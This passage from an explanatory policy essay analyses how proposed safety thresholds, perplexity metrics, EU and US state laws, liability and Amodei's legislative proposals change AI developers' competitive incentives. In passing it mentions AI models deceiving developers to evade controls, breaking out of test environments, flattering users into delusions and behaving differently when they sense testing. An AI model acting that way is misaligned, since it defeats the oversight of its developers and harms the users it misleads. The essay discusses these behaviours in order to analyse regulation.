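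Amodei acknowledges that the leading company can pull others upward with more force but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. If so, a company can give up a lead to fix a model without giving up the strategy. Anthropic has not always talked that way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who objected to a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better.

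Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry about the hiring evidence. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice they think its staff like to hear about. Other companies would then get a false idea of what matters to recruits. He calls this effect usually good, but it means the stories Amodei hears overstate how many people chose an employer for its caution.

### A common measure of progress

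Altman and Brockman described the assurance problem in their November statement, writing that OpenAI increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They gave the September pause as an example and said that it came "at a real competitive cost". They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a developer be required to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it crosses each successive threshold.

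Such thresholds need a measure of capability that all developers accept. The statement builds on a proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made on 22 November, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers usually work with its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(each token, given the text before it)

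where N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen. The lower the score, the better the predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the probability a model typically gives the correct token from 37% to 47%, which sounds like a small change given the mathematical results. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested.

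#### The measurement problem

Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and this alone can move a model across a limit on loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one developer's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,250, the models score 0.80 and 0.64 respectively. If scores below 0.70 were prohibited, only the second developer would have to stop.

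Dividing by the number of bytes in the passage instead of the number of tokens would remove that discrepancy. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested this, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers would also need a common set of test passages. Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies divide text into tokens the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test set. But once many companies have the test passages, somebody may train on them, by accident or deliberately.

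A harder problem is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki lists this as a weakness of the measure, since letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

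A limit on perplexity has a more basic problem when the concern is misbehaviour. An honest model and one that deceives its users can have the same perplexity, so the limit would stop both or neither. Altman and Brockman partly meet this objection by proposing that the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which would at least tie permission to proceed to something relevant to deception. But a model that developers can monitor may still misbehave, and somebody would have to decide how much misbehaviour is too much.

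PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. So at the start of December, rivals could compare perplexity scores but had no agreement to follow.

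Rivals still learn more about OpenAI's position from the published scores than they would from another call for restraint. Anthropic has not published its own scores. Mowshowitz thinks this may be partly for legal reasons, because the company is in the quiet period after its share sale until 14 December and could face awkward questions about why the figures weren't in its S-1.

### Which payoffs the rules change

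A law can change the competition between developers in three ways: it can make shipping a faulty model less profitable, forbid it, or give each developer more information about what the others are doing. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Rule | Main effect in the game | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lowers both payoffs from shipping, and can end sales in Europe | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
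| California's SB 53 | Mostly information, with small penalties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly information, with small penalties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Information | Passed in early 2026 |
| Liability | Lowers both payoffs from shipping, perhaps the lone shipper's more | Existing law |
| White House accord | Trust only | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
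| Amodei's proposals | Forbid shipping a model that fails its tests | Not law |

#### Europe

The European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

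For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, equal to the loss from 15 weeks of delay at the illustrative $100 million a week. But what matters to managers is the expected fine, and if they think there is a 20% chance of paying, that equals the loss from three weeks of delay. This could be enough to make them wait for a repair but hardly enough to make them train a replacement. The power to order a model's withdrawal is a stronger threat, because the company would lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted. The company could still use the model in its own research or sell it elsewhere.

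#### The American states

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks the promises in its framework can now break the law. The developer can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and justify any important change. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

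The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A delay that costs a company $100 million a week costs it that much in less than two hours, so the law barely changes the payoffs of companies this size. It does more for trust, because a rival that must publish its rules and report its incidents is easier to predict. Even that benefit depends on what the company puts in its framework. Calvin complains that the framework Anthropic wrote for the law is weaker than the company's own policy and has nothing binding on internal deployment.

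New York's legislature first passed a stricter RAISE Act, which would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the act, like the Illinois law, as transparency legislation. He says Anthropic supported these laws to give the public a better view of the risks, and that it is now time for something more binding.

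#### Liability

Courts can make shipping a faulty model less profitable without any new statute, because they make a company pay for some of the harm it causes outsiders by failing to take reasonable care. In judging whether a company took reasonable care, they may also look at what other developers did. A company will find it hard to argue that it was careful if its competitors delayed release to repair the fault it shipped, and easier if every company shipped the same fault.

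Liability could then penalise the lone shipper most, lowering the payoff that matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose expected damages take 2 points from a company that ships alone and half a point from each company when both ship. Shipping alone is then worth 3 points and shipping together is worth 1.5, so holding back is at least as good as shipping when the rival is at least 60% likely to hold back. But damages come late, as the lawsuits over GPT-4o show, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Amodei argues that regulation should add to existing liability and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

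#### The White House accord

The accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Nobody can enforce it in court, so it barely changes the payoffs. If it works at all, it works by raising p. A company that believes the others are submitting to real audits has less reason to rush.

Experience in other industries suggests this is a weak foundation. Askell and colleagues compare two US schemes of self-regulation. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. A likely reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. The accord bears a government's name but carries no such penalties.

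Antitrust law also limits voluntary agreements. It exists partly to stop companies from colluding against their customers, and competitors that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, because passing laws takes time.

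#### Amodei's proposed legislation

Amodei's proposals would stop developers from deciding for themselves whether to release a model. In his earlier essay, he proposed regulating AI much as aircraft are regulated. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

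Of the four risks, loss of control is the one that covers misbehaviour, at least when the misbehaviour is serious. A model that breaks out of its test environment could plausibly fail, but one that flatters people into delusions probably wouldn't, because flattery is not one of the four risks. Developers would still depend on customers and courts to deal with faults like that.

His November essay goes further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the essay's proposals: mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, safety thresholds that every developer must meet before continuing, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors. The wait is a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day rule. In the earlier example, where the previous model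 is nearly as helpful, it would set research back by six to nine days. If every developer had to wait, most of that delay would not put any of them behind the others.

Several critics think this is too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI, says AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz doubts that the testing rules would bind a reluctant company any better than audited risk assessments would.

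### Entrenched incumbents and foreign rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that incumbents get to write the rules for leading developers and then use them to shut out new competitors, since large companies can afford the lawyers. He also says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off.

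Anthropic gave its critics some reason for suspicion. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. According to Calvin, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous deployments, while making it very hard for the federal government to block them. In his November essay, Amodei argued instead that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

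A threshold of computing power would exempt most small companies, which weakens Le Pogam's objection somewhat, but it wouldn't help a company about to cross the threshold. If rules do keep newcomers out, they could either strengthen or weaken corrective selection. With fewer rivals, each developer has fewer others to trust, and in the race models a wider lead lets the leader put more effort into safety. But customers who dislike the behaviour of a protected incumbent's model also have fewer alternatives, so the incumbent has less reason to fear losing them.

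His point about officials is harder to dismiss. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best model, and its letter to the company did not explain the concern in detail. Officials who can block models for misbehaviour could use that power to punish companies for other reasons. Amodei's proposal limits the power to the four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism, though the courts would probably have to provide it.

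Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that national rules may lead countries to compete for AI companies by regulating less, because the companies can move fairly easily. Freedom Bunker doubts, with some sarcasm, that China would obey a speed limit set by Congress. American law can apply to a Chinese company that sells its model in the United States, just as European law can apply to an American company that sells in Europe. But neither can control what a foreign company trains at home or who downloads weights it has already published.

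Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that restricting chip exports can help protect its lead. But he also says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months. With that lead, the United States could require a delay of weeks to repair a model and still keep most of its advantage. A series of such delays, or a rule that held back every new generation for months, could use up much of it.

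The objection is also weaker against a rule on deception than against one on dangerous skills, because a deceptive foreign model would not make American models less honest.
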